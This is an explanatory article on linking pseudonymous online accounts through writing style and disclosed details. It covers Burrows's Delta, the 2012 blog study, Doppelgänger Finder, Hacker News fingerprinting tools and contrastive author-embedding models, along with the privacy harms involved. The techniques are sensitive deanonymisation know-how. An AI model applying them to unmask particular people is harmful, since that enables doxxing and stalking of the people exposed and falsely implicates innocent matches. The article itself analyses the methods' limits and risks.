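# Linking Pseudonymous Accounts by Their Writing: Privacy, Misuse and the Dispute over Publishing the Tools

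## How writing can connect two accounts

A pseudonymous account has a lasting username that does not show its owner's legal name. One person may hold several, on one site or on many, and the sites seldom show which accounts share an owner. The writing sometimes reveals this, because people keep the same habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing from place to place and mention the same jobs, towns and illnesses. Someone who compares enough text can therefore work out that two usernames belong to one person, or find the legal name behind a username. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, goes back to the late nineteenth century, when the American physicist Thomas Mendenhall compared word lengths in Shakespeare, Marlowe and Bacon. Software can now make such comparisons across whole websites, and the researchers who build it disagree about whether to release their programs and data.

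### Who writes under a pseudonym

Wanting to be anonymous online is common. In Pew Research Center's *Anonymity, Privacy, and Security Online* (2013), a survey of Americans, 59% of respondents said people should be able to use the internet completely anonymously. Among internet users, 86% had taken at least one step to mask their behaviour or avoid tracking, though these steps include far more than the use of usernames. When asked directly, only 18% said they hid or masked their identity.

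Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, summarise interviews that an earlier team held with 44 people on several continents about why they sought anonymity. The interviewees feared people they knew (relatives, employers, teachers, former partners), governments and companies, other members of the same online community, and strangers such as stalkers and scammers. Employers and former partners are hard to hide from because they already have samples of the writer's prose and know a good deal about the writer's life.

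Linking accounts can have serious consequences for people who write about sexual abuse. Drexel University's *Survivors of Sexual Abuse Find Support In Online 'Anonymity'* describes a study of three abuse-related forums on Reddit. The researchers sampled 200 of more than 2,000 posts written over ten months of 2014. About half came from ordinary pseudonymous accounts and half from "throwaways", which people open for a single use to gain some extra anonymity.

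*What drives us to be anonymous online* (University of Queensland, 2024) reports two main motives for anonymity, self-expression and toxic behaviour, based on a survey of more than 1,300 people who also kept a diary of their online behaviour for a week. In *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, Guo and Caine (2025) studied moderation logs from 340 Reddit forums over three months of 2019 and found that moderators removed posts from throwaway accounts more often than posts from ordinary ones. Anonymity protects both abuse survivors and harassers, so a tool that removes it will expose both.

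### Anonymous, pseudonymous, unlinkable

In an invented example, a night-shift nurse at a small coastal hospital has posted for nine years as lugger52 on a forum for people who restore wooden boats. People there trust her advice. For the past eighteen months she has also posted as greyheron on a forum for people trying to stop drinking. Her employer doesn't know about either account, and members of each forum don't know about her account on the other.

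*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers, defines a person as anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out from a set of people with the same attributes, called the "anonymity set". The size of that set depends on what the observer knows. For a stranger, greyheron could be any of millions of English speakers with a drink problem, but a colleague who reads that she works nights on a ward overlooking a harbour may be able to narrow the set to four people.

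Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, point out that "anonymous" describes how identifiable someone is, while "pseudonymous" describes only the use of a substitute name, which may protect its holder well or hardly at all. Their range runs from a nickname that a person uses everywhere, which ends up standing for them much as a legal name does, to a pseudonym used for only one transaction. Most forum accounts fall somewhere in between.

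Two items are unlinkable when an observer cannot tell, with enough confidence to be useful, whether they are related. An observer who discovers that lugger52 and greyheron belong to the same person has linked them, even without knowing her name. Cooper and colleagues distinguish "correlation" (combining pieces of information about someone) from "identification" (tying information to a particular individual), but warn that correlation often leads to identification.

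A lasting username lets its holder build a reputation, as Pfitzmann and Hansen note, but it also accumulates text. The standard advice is to attach little personal data to a pseudonym, use it in few places, and take a new one for each new activity. Throwaway users follow this advice. According to earlier research that Guo and Caine cite, people use 96.3% of Reddit throwaways three times or fewer. But the advice comes from a literature largely concerned with identifiers, such as device numbers and email addresses, and a new username doesn't change the writer's habits.

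### Verification, attribution, linking, profiling

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, come from the same writer. A verifier given every post from the accounts lugger52 and greyheron returns a judgement on that pair alone.

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding which person wrote a text, either from a closed list of candidates or from everyone. Here the input might be greyheron's longest post and writing samples from the twelve nurses on her ward. *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2025), a paper about detecting machine-written text, explains that a closed list helps so much because the software only has to find the nearest candidate. With fewer than 20 candidates, attribution typically works well, even from short samples. It gets worse as the list grows, though researchers have made it work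 with several thousand candidates by allowing the software to return no answer. If the real author is not among the twelve nurses, software that must pick one will name an innocent nurse.

Verification is difficult for a different reason. Nobody can collect a representative sample of the text that greyheron did not write, so the developer has to decide how similar a text must be to count as greyheron's without seeing most of what the verifier must reject.

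Account linking is the task of finding which accounts, on one site or several, belong to the same person. The searcher starts with all the members of the boat forum and the drinking forum rather than a likely pair. Author profiling is the task of guessing traits such as age, gender, occupation or personality from someone's writing, and it involves no second account. A profile of greyheron might describe a woman in her fifties who works as a nurse and lives by the sea, but it would not name her.

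Profiling shortens the list of possible authors, which is why it matters for deanonymisation, meaning the linking of an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real identity. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes deanonymisation as two steps, profiling the person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity.

### From a verifier to a search

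A verifier can be used to link accounts by comparing one account with many others. Suppose someone has greyheron's posts and wants to find the same writer in a candidate pool of the boat forum's 100,000 accounts. The software first turns each account's text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) arranged so that similar texts lie close together. It then scores greyheron against every candidate. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026), which concerns the authorship of program code, describes a simple way to compute such a score. It averages the vectors of a person's known samples into a single profile, then measures the angle between that profile and the new sample. A smaller angle gives a higher score. When the software sorts the 100,000 scores, lugger52 may appear near the top.

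Some account will always rank first, even if the nurse never used the boat forum. So the searcher sets a threshold and abstains, giving no answer, whenever the best score falls below it. In some of their tests, Lermen and colleagues instead applied the threshold to the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up, reasoning that a true match should score well above the others.

Precision and recall measure how well such a search performs. Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the search finds. Suppose 1,000 people each have a second account in the pool. If the software declares ten matches and nine are correct, its precision is 90% and its recall is 0.9%. Raising the threshold for declaring a match usually raises precision and lowers recall, so either figure alone means little.

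### Why rare matches are hard to find

In the nurse example, there are 100,000 candidates, and exactly one of them is lugger52. A good verifier might correctly label 90% of true pairs "same writer" and wrongly give that label to only one in 1,000 pairs by different writers.

A single search involves 99,999 comparisons with wrong accounts. If one in 1,000 of these wrongly scores above the threshold, the search flags about 100 wrong accounts, alongside an expected 0.9 correct matches. Precision is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 100), or just under 1%, so someone who picked a flagged account at random and publicly named its owner as greyheron would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

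| False alarms per comparison | Wrong accounts flagged, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision, the verifier can raise only about one false alarm per million comparisons, a thousandfold improvement. The table is optimistic because it holds the hit rate at 90%, whereas a stricter threshold normally misses more true matches. If the hit rate fell to 45%, 90% precision would require one false alarm per two million comparisons.

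Searching for every linked pair at once produces even more false matches. Among 100,000 accounts there are about five billion possible pairs. If 1,000 of those pairs are real and the verifier catches 900, then at one false alarm per 1,000 comparisons it also flags about five million false pairs. Reaching 90% precision would require one false alarm per 50 million comparisons.

This is why a verifier's headline accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well it works as a search tool. ROC-AUC, a popular measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false pair. The verifier that was right under 1% of the time in the nurse's case would still have an ROC-AUC of about 0.95 or better out of 1. Average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall, is stricter because it depends on how rare the true pairs are. *Evaluating Static and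 Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* notes that it can stay low even while ROC-AUC shows the ranking improving.

A large pool doesn't make everyone safe. The first pass has cut 100,000 accounts to about 101, few enough for a searcher to examine closely. If a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the expected number of wrong accounts falls from 100 to 0.1, the expected number of right ones is 0.81, and precision rises to 89%. Independence is a big assumption, since two tests that both count commas will make mistakes on the same people. A second test that uses a different kind of evidence comes closer to meeting it. The language-model experiments of February 2026 also had two stages, in which embeddings produced a shortlist and a model then read it.

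So far the nurse has always had a second account to find. In reality a searcher usually does not know that, and Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Let π be the share of the people searched for who really do have a match in the pool. Then

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is the recall. FMR is the share of people *with* a match for whom the search returns the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people *without* a match for whom it returns any account. Suppose a method finds the right account for half the people who have one, and returns a wrong account 2% of the time whether or not a right one exists. If everyone has a match (π = 1), precision is 96%. If only one person in a hundred does, precision drops to 20% with the same software. Many laboratory tests use π = 1 because researchers need known answers to score against, so readers of any precision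 figure should check what share of the people searched for had a match.

### Style signal and content signal

Two kinds of evidence could connect lugger52 and greyheron. Style signal is evidence from how a person writes. For example, both accounts might write "anyways", open sentences with "Mind you" and never use a semicolon. Content signal is evidence from what a person writes about or discloses, such as both accounts mentioning night shifts, a tidal harbour and a collie with a bad hip. Lermen and colleagues group both kinds under the name "micro-data", with examples ranging from living in Texas to never capitalising sentences.

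The content of posts can help link accounts because each personal detail reduces the number of people who could have written them. Krsek and colleagues give the example of a woman in the United States, who is one of about 170 million. Adding that she plays tennis reduces the figure to around 11 million, and adding that she is 22, lives in Arkansas and plays at a particular court can leave few people. None of these facts is secret or very interesting, and people judge disclosures one at a time, so they can overlook how the details add up across years of posts.

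Research on authorship treats shared topic as a confound because it can make texts by different people look alike. Two strangers who both restore boats will often write "bilge" and "garboard", and a verifier that relies on vocabulary will score them as the same writer. In a forensic setting, such as an investigation into who sent a threatening letter, that error can implicate an innocent person. The same verifier would also miss that one person wrote lugger52's posts on planking and greyheron's on cravings, because they have few subject words in common. A careful test therefore includes texts by one author on different subjects and texts by different authors on the same subject. Bevendorff and colleagues make a related point, warning that verification results come out too optimistic unless researchers pay close attention to how they compose their text samples.

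Authorship research would control for what a text is about, but someone who only wants to know who greyheron is has no reason to. A mention of the collie is as useful to them as a comma habit, and probably more useful. Lermen and colleagues say openly that they use meaning as their primary signal. I would separate two things that "topic" combines, though.

Thousands of people are interested in boats, so sharing that interest only slightly narrows the pool of candidates. A rare detail is far stronger evidence, and a person can check it by reading the posts, which is not possible with a similarity score. Content can still mislead, because people invent things on forums, and two different people may both be nurses who own collies. A writer can also leave out a detail like her dog more easily than she can drop verbal habits she may not know she has.

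### Three threat models

Lermen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of search by what the searcher has at the start and what he wants at the end.

The first kind of linking goes from an account to a legal name. Suppose greyheron offends a man on the drinking forum, and he wants to publish her identity, which is known as doxxing. He has only her posts. The candidates are everyone who has left a public trace under a legal name, on staff pages, professional profiles or local news sites. Few of those traces read like forum posts, so her style helps him little, and he relies mostly on details she mentioned, such as the harbour and the night shifts.

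A former partner would search in the opposite direction, starting with the nurse's name and looking for the hidden account she uses now. He has years of her messages to compare, and his pool may be a single site, but he can't be sure she has an account there. This is the low-π case, and unless he is quick to abstain from naming a match, he is likely to mistake a stranger's confessions for hers.

Someone can search from one account to another without knowing a legal name for either, whether to gather one user's scattered activity or to connect an abandoned account to its successor. The link can still expose a legal name, as doxxing does, because a name found for one account also identifies the owner of the other. If lugger52 once posted a photograph showing her boat's registration number, anyone who links that account to greyheron can name the person behind both. Cooper and colleagues describe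 the same mechanism in server logs, where a site that does not check who its users are may make them identifiable by matching its logs against those of a site that does. The damage is hard to undo because, as Pfitzmann and Hansen observe, knowledge of who holds a pseudonym does not normally decrease.

### Practical obscurity

For most of the internet's history, few people would have put this much effort into linking a nurse's accounts. greyheron's posts are public, so anyone could have read them all, noted the collie and the harbour, and searched other forums for the same details. But that takes hours of skilled work, which investigators kept for high-value targets. Protection that comes only from the effort needed to find something out is called practical obscurity.

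Lermen and colleagues argue that this protection no longer holds because language models pick up the same signals as a skilled investigator at a much lower cost. Each profile in their open-web test cost between $1 and $4 to run. They concede that the test profiles, which came from people who had publicly linked their accounts to their names, were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Their claim is therefore stronger for people who disclose a lot about themselves than for those who post rarely and reveal little.

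Searching is only part of the work, because base rates still make it hard to be sure a match is right. A newspaper that must not name the wrong person has to check its shortlist, which is slow when a large pool contains many near matches. A harasser doesn't need to be sure and can act on whichever account ranks first. If he is wrong, his messages go to a stranger who has never visited the drinking forum.

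## Linking authors by counting words: 100,000 blogs, underground forums and Hacker News

Software could rank accounts by similarity in writing style long before language models could analyze the posts. The simplest method counts common words, and literary scholars developed it to work out who wrote disputed texts.

### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the Australian literary scholar John Burrows published the measure now known as Burrows's Delta. It compares how often each writer uses the most common words in a collection of texts, such as "the", "of" and "but", and so ignores nearly everything the texts are about.

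Raw percentages make a poor comparison, because writers vary much more in their use of some words than of others. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the average boat-forum member's words, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.6 percentage points. "But" makes up 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A member whose rate for "the" is 5.6% is nothing special. A member whose rate for "but" is 0.7% stands out, even though the gap in percentage points is smaller. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation puts the two on one scale, and the result is a z-score:

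z = (writer's rate − average rate) / standard deviation

Here are the z-scores of three invented accounts on three words:

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | A's rate | A's z-score | B's z-score | C's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0% | 0.6 | 5.6% | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| of | 2.4% | 0.4 | 2.0% | −1 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| but | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.7% | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Delta is the average difference between two accounts' z-scores, ignoring minus signs. For A and B the differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.3. For A and C they are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which average 1.83. If A is lugger52, the nurse's boat-forum account, B is the better candidate for her second account.

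Real analyses count a few hundred different words, and using too many makes the results worse. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, ran into this problem in 2025 when he built a style-matching tool for Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He began with the 10,000 most common words on the site. These included "Redis", so the tool kept matching him with people who discussed the same subjects. He then read papers that gave the best range as 150 to 500 words, and he settled on 350.

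Delta also needs a lot of text. In 200 words, one extra "but" raises a writer's rate by half a percentage point, which in the table above raises the z-score by 5, twice the gap between A and C for that word. In 4,500 words, it raises the z-score by only about 0.2.

### The 2012 blog study

Delta usually stores known writing samples and finds the one nearest to a new text. Machine-learning researchers call such methods "lazy", and some had supposed that nothing more complex would work for authorship. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) got more complex classifiers to work with 100,000 candidate authors. Stylometry had previously handled about 300, according to Narayanan's own account of the project, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). An Israeli team had reached 10,000, but its method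 used more than style.

The researchers reduced each blog post to about 1,200 numbers, including the rates of function words (the grammatical words that Delta also uses) and capitalised words, the number of words that occur only once, and measurements of sentence structure. They removed signatures and markup so that the software could not match two posts by a copied footer, and left out words that revealed the subject. The classifier then learned a boundary between each author's posts and everyone else's, and assigned an anonymous post to the author whose boundary the post fitted best. Combining two very different classifiers worked better than either alone.

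In the main experiment, the researchers removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous and ranked all 100,000 blogs as possible sources. The right blog ranked first in 20% of cases and in the top 20 in 35%. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. For authors with 40 to 50 known posts, the right blog ranked first in 30–35% of cases. The average author had 20 known posts.

When the software answered only if it was confident, its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, but its recall halved to 10%. At those rates, it would correctly identify about 10,000 of the 100,000 bloggers and match up to 2,500 others to the wrong blog.

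The true blog was always in the pool, though, which is the favourable case (π = 1 in the previous section). If only one person in ten had a blog there, and the software named a wrong blog for 2.5% of people whether or not their true blog was in the pool, precision would fall from 80% to 29%.

A second experiment was closer to the nurse's situation, since she writes about different things in different places. Narayanan and his co-authors searched 3.5 million Google profiles for people who listed more than one blog, and found about 2,000 pairs. They removed one blog of a pair and looked for the other among the remaining 99,999. The right blog came first about 12% of the time. When the method could abstain, precision rose to over 50% and recall again halved, to about 6%.

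Narayanan called these results early lower bounds because he expected better classifiers to raise the accuracy. He also pointed out that the software was designed to ignore evidence, such as topic, that a real investigator would use. Someone with a shortlist of 20 could check topics and locations by hand. The police could ask a blog host when each suspect had logged in and compare those times with the times of the anonymous posts. This makes the top-20 figure at least as important as the top-1 figure. But the method can only find people who have already published a good deal under another name. The paper's abstract warns that a whistleblower might be unmasked, but this search poses little risk to one who has never kept a blog.

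### Doppelgänger Finder

A forum moderator who suspects members of running duplicate accounts has a different problem, because there is no anonymous text to start from and any two members might be the same person. Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues designed a method for this case in *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014) and tested it on four criminal forums, whose members called a duplicate account a "doppelgänger". Unknown parties had leaked the forums' complete databases, including private messages. One forum was mainly in Russian, one in English and two in German, and their members traded in stolen card numbers, hacked accounts and spam.

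Ordinary attribution software cannot detect that two accounts share an owner. If it trains on every account, it assigns each text to the account that the text came from. So the researchers left one account out at a time. To compare A with B, they trained a classifier on every account except A and then used it to attribute A's texts. The classifier had to divide its probability among the other accounts, and if one person ran both A and B, B should receive an unusually large share. They repeated the test with B left out, multiplied the two probabilities, and declared a match if the product passed a threshold.

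The second direction matters because the method must attribute A's texts to one of the other authors, and it may choose B only because nobody else is closer. In that case, it will probably not attribute B's texts to A, and the product will stay low.

The classifier counted short sequences of characters, punctuation, parts of speech and function words, as well as "leetspeak", slang that replaces letters with numbers. Lists of stolen goods made two sellers with similar stock look like one writer. In the team's simpler attribution tests, removing those lists and adapting the features to the forums raised accuracy by 10 to 15%. Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 4,500 words per author, so the team left out anyone who had written less.

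| Test | Accounts | True pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs used to tune the method | 100 | 50 | 90% | 94% |
| Blogs held back for testing | 100 | 50 | 90% | 92% |
| Two German forums combined | 179 | 28 | 85% | 82% |

The blogs came from the 2012 collection. When Afroz and colleagues checked the pairs, they found that many were group blogs with several writers and discarded them. Some of the "same author" pairs in the earlier test may therefore not have shared an author. The 94% recall reported in the abstract comes from the blogs they used for tuning, but the method did almost as well on the blogs they held back.

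Earlier researchers had usually tested such methods by splitting one person's writing into two pretend accounts. Afroz and colleagues found that methods that measure the distance between two accounts, as Delta does, did much worse on separate blogs that people had actually created. One version did about as well as guessing. They did not try to tune these methods, so the comparison somewhat favors their own.

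To test the method on forums, the researchers needed people known to have two accounts, so they looked for email addresses that appeared on both German forums. The software missed about five of the 28 pairs and wrongly linked four others. But people who reuse an email address are not trying very hard to hide. Hundreds of members had registered with disposable addresses, and the test could not measure how well the method works on them.

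The researchers therefore also ran the software inside one forum, Carders, where nobody had a list of which accounts belonged to the same person. The 221 members with enough private messages made 24,310 possible pairs. The researchers read the messages of the 21 highest-scoring pairs, looking for shared contact numbers, matching signatures and admissions. They judged ten pairs to be certain duplicates and three to be probable ones. Two were unclear, and the other six were probably or certainly different people. The twelve highest-scoring pairs were all certain or probable duplicates. One false match was between two people who shared a computer, worked together and visited each other's homes.

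This is good evidence that the highest scores meant something. However, the strongest confirmation was usually a contact number that appeared in both accounts' messages, and the software's features included short sequences of digits, so a shared number could have raised a pair's score as well as confirming the match.

The test pools were far smaller than the 100,000 blogs used in 2012. A pool of 179 accounts contains about 15,900 wrong pairs, so four false matches is a rate of roughly one in 4,000. At that rate, searching all five billion pairs in a pool of 100,000 accounts would produce more than a million false matches. The same threshold would not work either, because a classifier that divides its probability among more accounts gives each of them less. The larger pool would also need much more computation, because the method trains a separate classifier for every account on all the others.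 A set of 100 blogs took ten minutes on a laptop, but 100,000 accounts would need 100,000 classifiers. Afroz and colleagues intended their ranking for an analyst who would check the pairs by hand, starting at the top.

### Two tools for Hacker News

In November 2022 a student posting as costco released a much simpler search that anyone could use. Visitors to the site, announced in *Show HN* (costco, 2022), could enter any Hacker News username and see the 20 accounts with the most similar writing. The student built it with a little Python and a server rented for $8, and said the aim was to show how easily such a tool could erode privacy.

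For each account, the program counted the 200 most common single words, the 200 most common two-word phrases and the 200 most common three-word phrases. It did the same for sequences of one, two and three characters, for 1,200 counts in all. It then compared accounts by the cosine similarity of their lists of counts, which is 1 when the counts are in the same proportions. A name appeared in bold when each account was in the other's top 20. This test, which costco came up with, was a cruder version of the two-way test in Doppelgänger Finder.

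More than 500 comments followed, many from people who had looked themselves up. One user said the site had found all of their roughly ten old accounts. Another had created an account to test whether an artificial style could defeat this sort of analysis, and the site found that account too. But a user with no other accounts got a list with 19 of its 20 names in bold and every score above 0.6. Another commenter put the precision of the bold names at "maybe 30%". costco replied that false positives get worse as the number of possible authors grows.

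No score cleanly separated right matches from wrong ones. Some users' real second accounts scored about 0.3 or 0.45, while others saw strangers' accounts score 0.66. costco thought anything above 0.9 was almost certainly the same person, and few users reported scores that high. These reports don't measure the tool's accuracy, because people chose whether to report, and anyone whose secret account had appeared on the list had a good reason to say nothing.

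The thread also gave an early example of how a doubtful match can come to be treated as fact. Commenters argued over whether one account secretly belonged to a prominent member of the site. costco thought it probably did, mainly because of interests and habits mentioned in the account's comments. Others answered that half the site shared those interests and that plenty of users imitated that member's style. Less than a year later, *Linking Alt Accounts* (jefftk, 2023) counted the match among the tool's successes without mentioning the dispute.

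One user called the site evil, while others preferred a public demonstration to companies and governments doing the same thing quietly. The hosts of the security podcast Open Source Security (2022) thought such tools made anonymity much harder but were not surprised by them. A few commenters noticed that the site could collect private information, since a visitor who types in several usernames in a row has probably told the operator which accounts they own. costco said they had switched off the server's logs, but admitted that visitors had no way to check.

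jefftk had meanwhile tried the same idea on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites with overlapping memberships. Given half of the text, the software could consistently link accounts to the other half, and it also found one private second account that jefftk already knew about. He published neither the code nor the scores.

By April 2025 costco's site had disappeared, and antirez set out to rebuild it from an archive of Hacker News comments up to 2023. The 2022 announcement had left out important details, such as how many words to use. He converted each user's frequencies for the 350 most common words into z-scores, as Delta does, but compared the results by cosine similarity instead of averaging the differences. Both methods rank the accounts in the table above the same way, with a cosine of nearly 1 for A and B and about −0.94 for A and C.

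To check the tool, antirez split individual users' comments into two sets and entered them as separate accounts. For most of the users he tried, a search for one half returned the other, often in first place. He did not report how many users he tested or how often the search failed. Afroz and colleagues had found this kind of test too easy, since both halves come from one person writing on one site about much the same things. The tool's resemblance to the earlier one is not independent support either, because antirez chose his word count partly by matching an archived page of the 2022 results.

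He warned that most of the accounts a search returns belong to other people who write alike, because many secret accounts contain too little text to match. Even so, when grep_it (2025) shared the project on Hacker News in *Reproducing Hacker News writing style fingerprinting*, a user who changes accounts every year or two reported, from a newly opened account, that three of their old ones were in the top four results.

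The demonstration used 700 megabytes of memory on a small server, and antirez said he might have to take it down. Taking it down would inconvenience casual users more than determined ones, because he also published the code with instructions for reproducing every step. costco had hesitated to release the 2022 code for fear of making such searches normal.

### Where counting breaks down

All of these methods work less well when there is little text. Pennekamp, Henze and colleagues (2019), in *Hi Doppelgänger*, adapted a duplicate-account detector to reader comments on three news sites, where a comment might be 50 to 1,000 characters long. They called the approach promising, but their results from real comment sections were preliminary and gave only indications of duplicates. Someone who opens an account, posts twice and abandons it leaves almost no text to analyze. This tactic kept people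 from trading on the criminal forums, where members first had to build up a history of posts.

A change of genre can reduce accuracy as much as a shortage of words, because it alters the rates that the software compares. *Blogs and Twitter Feeds* measured this with groups of 15 authors. Software trained on blogs named the right author of other blog posts 93% of the time, and software trained on tweets did so for other tweets 98% of the time. When software trained on blogs was tested on tweets, accuracy fell to 25%, against about 7% for guessing. An extended version of Doppelgänger Finder recovered much of the loss. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) added Reddit comments and again saw accuracy drop steeply from one kind of text to another. These pools were small, and the same drop would matter far more in a search through 100,000 people.

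The nurse's two accounts are both on forums, so her pursuer avoids the worst of this problem. But Narayanan also counts tone and state of mind as context, and advice on planking a hull reads differently from a post written at four in the morning about wanting a drink. A writer's style also changes over time. The Hacker News user with about ten old accounts found that the oldest matched the other early ones, while the current account matched the later ones.

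Word counts can also identify a group instead of one person. Several Russian speakers saw other apparent Russian speakers on their lists, and one suspected the cause was missing articles ("a" and "the"). antirez, who is Italian, saw from his results that he overused simple words, and he thought the method was good at telling native speakers from everyone else. On a mostly American site, a foreign writer's unusual "the" count quickly narrows the field, but it can't separate the remaining candidates because they share it.

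Word counting is still in use. Delta is one of the standard classifiers in stylo, a free stylometry package that *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026) used to test ways of disguising a text. In all the methods above, a person chose what the software should count, such as 350 common words or 1,200 features of a blog post. Later researchers instead trained neural networks on large collections of accounts to place one person's texts close together, and the networks learned which features were useful.

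## Models trained on Reddit to recognise authors

A banned Reddit user can open a new account within minutes. Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, proposed identifying such users by how and when they post. They trained a neural network on the posts of a million users to turn any group of posts into an embedding, so that the embeddings of a banned user's old and new accounts should be close together.

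### Usernames as free labels

Training a model to recognise authors requires many pairs of texts by the same author and many pairs by different authors. Building such a collection is slow. Afroz and colleagues had to check their blog pairs and discard many of them. Reddit puts a username on every comment, so a copy of the site is already labelled. Khan and colleagues built the Million User Dataset from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. It contains 300 million posts that a million accounts published between July 2015 and June 2016. They kept only accounts with 100 to 1,000 posts. The lower limit ensured enough history to sample from, and the upper limit excluded some bots and spammers.

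But a username identifies an account, and one person may have several. If lugger52 and greyheron were both in the dataset, training would treat the nurse as two people and push her accounts apart, when the network is meant to bring them together. The harm is probably small, since any two particular accounts among a million are rarely compared in training.

### Contrastive training, step by step

Later in 2021, a team from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University trained a second network on the same million users. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, called it LUAR. Its training repeats five steps:

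1. The program picks 128 authors at random and takes two groups of posts from each, 256 groups in all. A group has between 1 and 16 consecutive posts, and the program uses an excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each post.
2. The network, which began as a model for comparing the meanings of sentences, turns each group into 512 numbers.
3. The program scales each list of numbers to length 1, so that multiplying two lists together entry by entry and adding up the results gives their cosine similarity.
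4. It compares every group with the other 255 and computes a score, which is high when the most similar group is the one by the same author.
5. It adjusts the network slightly to raise the score, then starts again with another 128 authors.

The score in step 4 is

Σ_{i∈I} (1/|P(i)|) · Σ_{j∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_j/τ) / Σ_{k∈I, k≠i} exp(z_i·z_k/τ) ]

I is the set of 256 groups, i is one of them, and z_i is its scaled list of numbers. P(i) is the set of other groups by the same author, and |P(i)| is the size of that set. With two groups per author, P(i) has one member, so the inner sum has one term. The letter k runs over all 255 other groups. The fraction in square brackets is therefore the true partner's share of the total similarity, and it works like the probability of picking the right partner. Its logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and falls steeply as the probability shrinks. To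 raise the score, training must increase the top of the fraction, which pulls groups by one author together, or decrease the rest of the bottom, which pushes other authors away. (A "loss" is usually something to minimise, so programmers put a minus sign in front of this formula.)

The temperature τ, which LUAR sets to 0.01, controls how strongly the fraction depends on the strangers most similar to the author. Suppose a group has a similarity of 0.80 with its true partner and 0.75 with the closest stranger. Dividing by 0.01 gives 80 and 75, and the exponential of 80 is about 148 times that of 75, so the fraction is about 99%. If the stranger's similarity were 0.85, the fraction would drop below 1%. A stranger at 0.50 would contribute practically nothing. The model therefore learns mostly from strangers who write very much like the author.

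Khan and colleagues used the triplet loss, an older formula related to this one. It compares one group of posts with a second by the same author and a third by somebody else, and penalises the network unless the second is closer to the first than the third is, by at least a fixed margin.

Either network can embed posts by people who were not in its training data. Doppelgänger Finder needed a separate classifier for every account, but an embedding model processes each account once, and comparing two accounts then takes a few hundred multiplications.

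### How often the right account came up

Researchers score such searches with recall at 8 (R@8), the share of searches with the right account in the first eight results. They also use mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across searches of 1 divided by the right account's position, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1.

For their ranking test, Khan and colleagues took two groups of 16 posts from each of about 111,000 accounts and used one group to search for the other. Their results depended heavily on what the network could see:

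| Information in the embedding | R@8 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Text, hour of posting, subreddit | 76% | 0.63 |
| Text, hour of posting | 59% | 0.45 |
| Text only | 51% | 0.37 |

Much of the top score came from information about which subreddits, or topic forums, people post in. That would not help anyone looking for the nurse, whose accounts belong to different forums. LUAR, which uses only text, raised R@8 to 66% and MRR to 0.50 on the same test accounts. The two groups of posts being matched still came from a single account, the kind of test that Afroz and colleagues had found too easy, and every search had a correct match.

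More text also helped Khan and colleagues' full network, whose MRR rose from 0.36 with 8 posts per group to 0.52 with 12 and 0.63 with 16.

Their second test was closer to enforcing a ban. Within one busy subreddit at a time, they took 100 posts from each of 100 "banned" accounts and compared them with four later posts from each of 5,000 accounts, including the same 100. Because all the posts came from one subreddit, the network could not rely on differences in users' interests. At the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, the network missed 13% of true matches and wrongly matched 13% of other pairs. For the best word-counting baseline, both rates were 34%.

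An error rate of 13% would still be too high for automatic bans. For each banned account, the network would flag about 660 innocent accounts among the 5,000, along with the one true match. Khan and colleagues also evaluated their method by weighting a wrong ban twice as heavily as a missed one and assuming that one comparison in 20 was a true match. Even at the best threshold, its total weighted error was 79% of what it would be if no accounts were ever linked.

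### From Reddit to reviews and fan fiction

Rivera Soto's team tested whether a network trained on one kind of writing would work on another. They trained separate versions on Reddit, on Amazon reviews by 100,000 people and on fan fiction (amateur stories about existing characters), then tested each version on all three without further training. The test pools contained about 35,000 Amazon reviewers and 16,456 fan-fiction authors. Because the pools differ in size, the figures below are comparable only within a column.

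| R@8 | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit | 66% | 69% | 42% |
| Trained on Amazon | 24% | 83% | 36% |
| Trained on fan fiction | 12% | 29% | 51% |
| Word counts from the same site | 10% | 32% | 31% |

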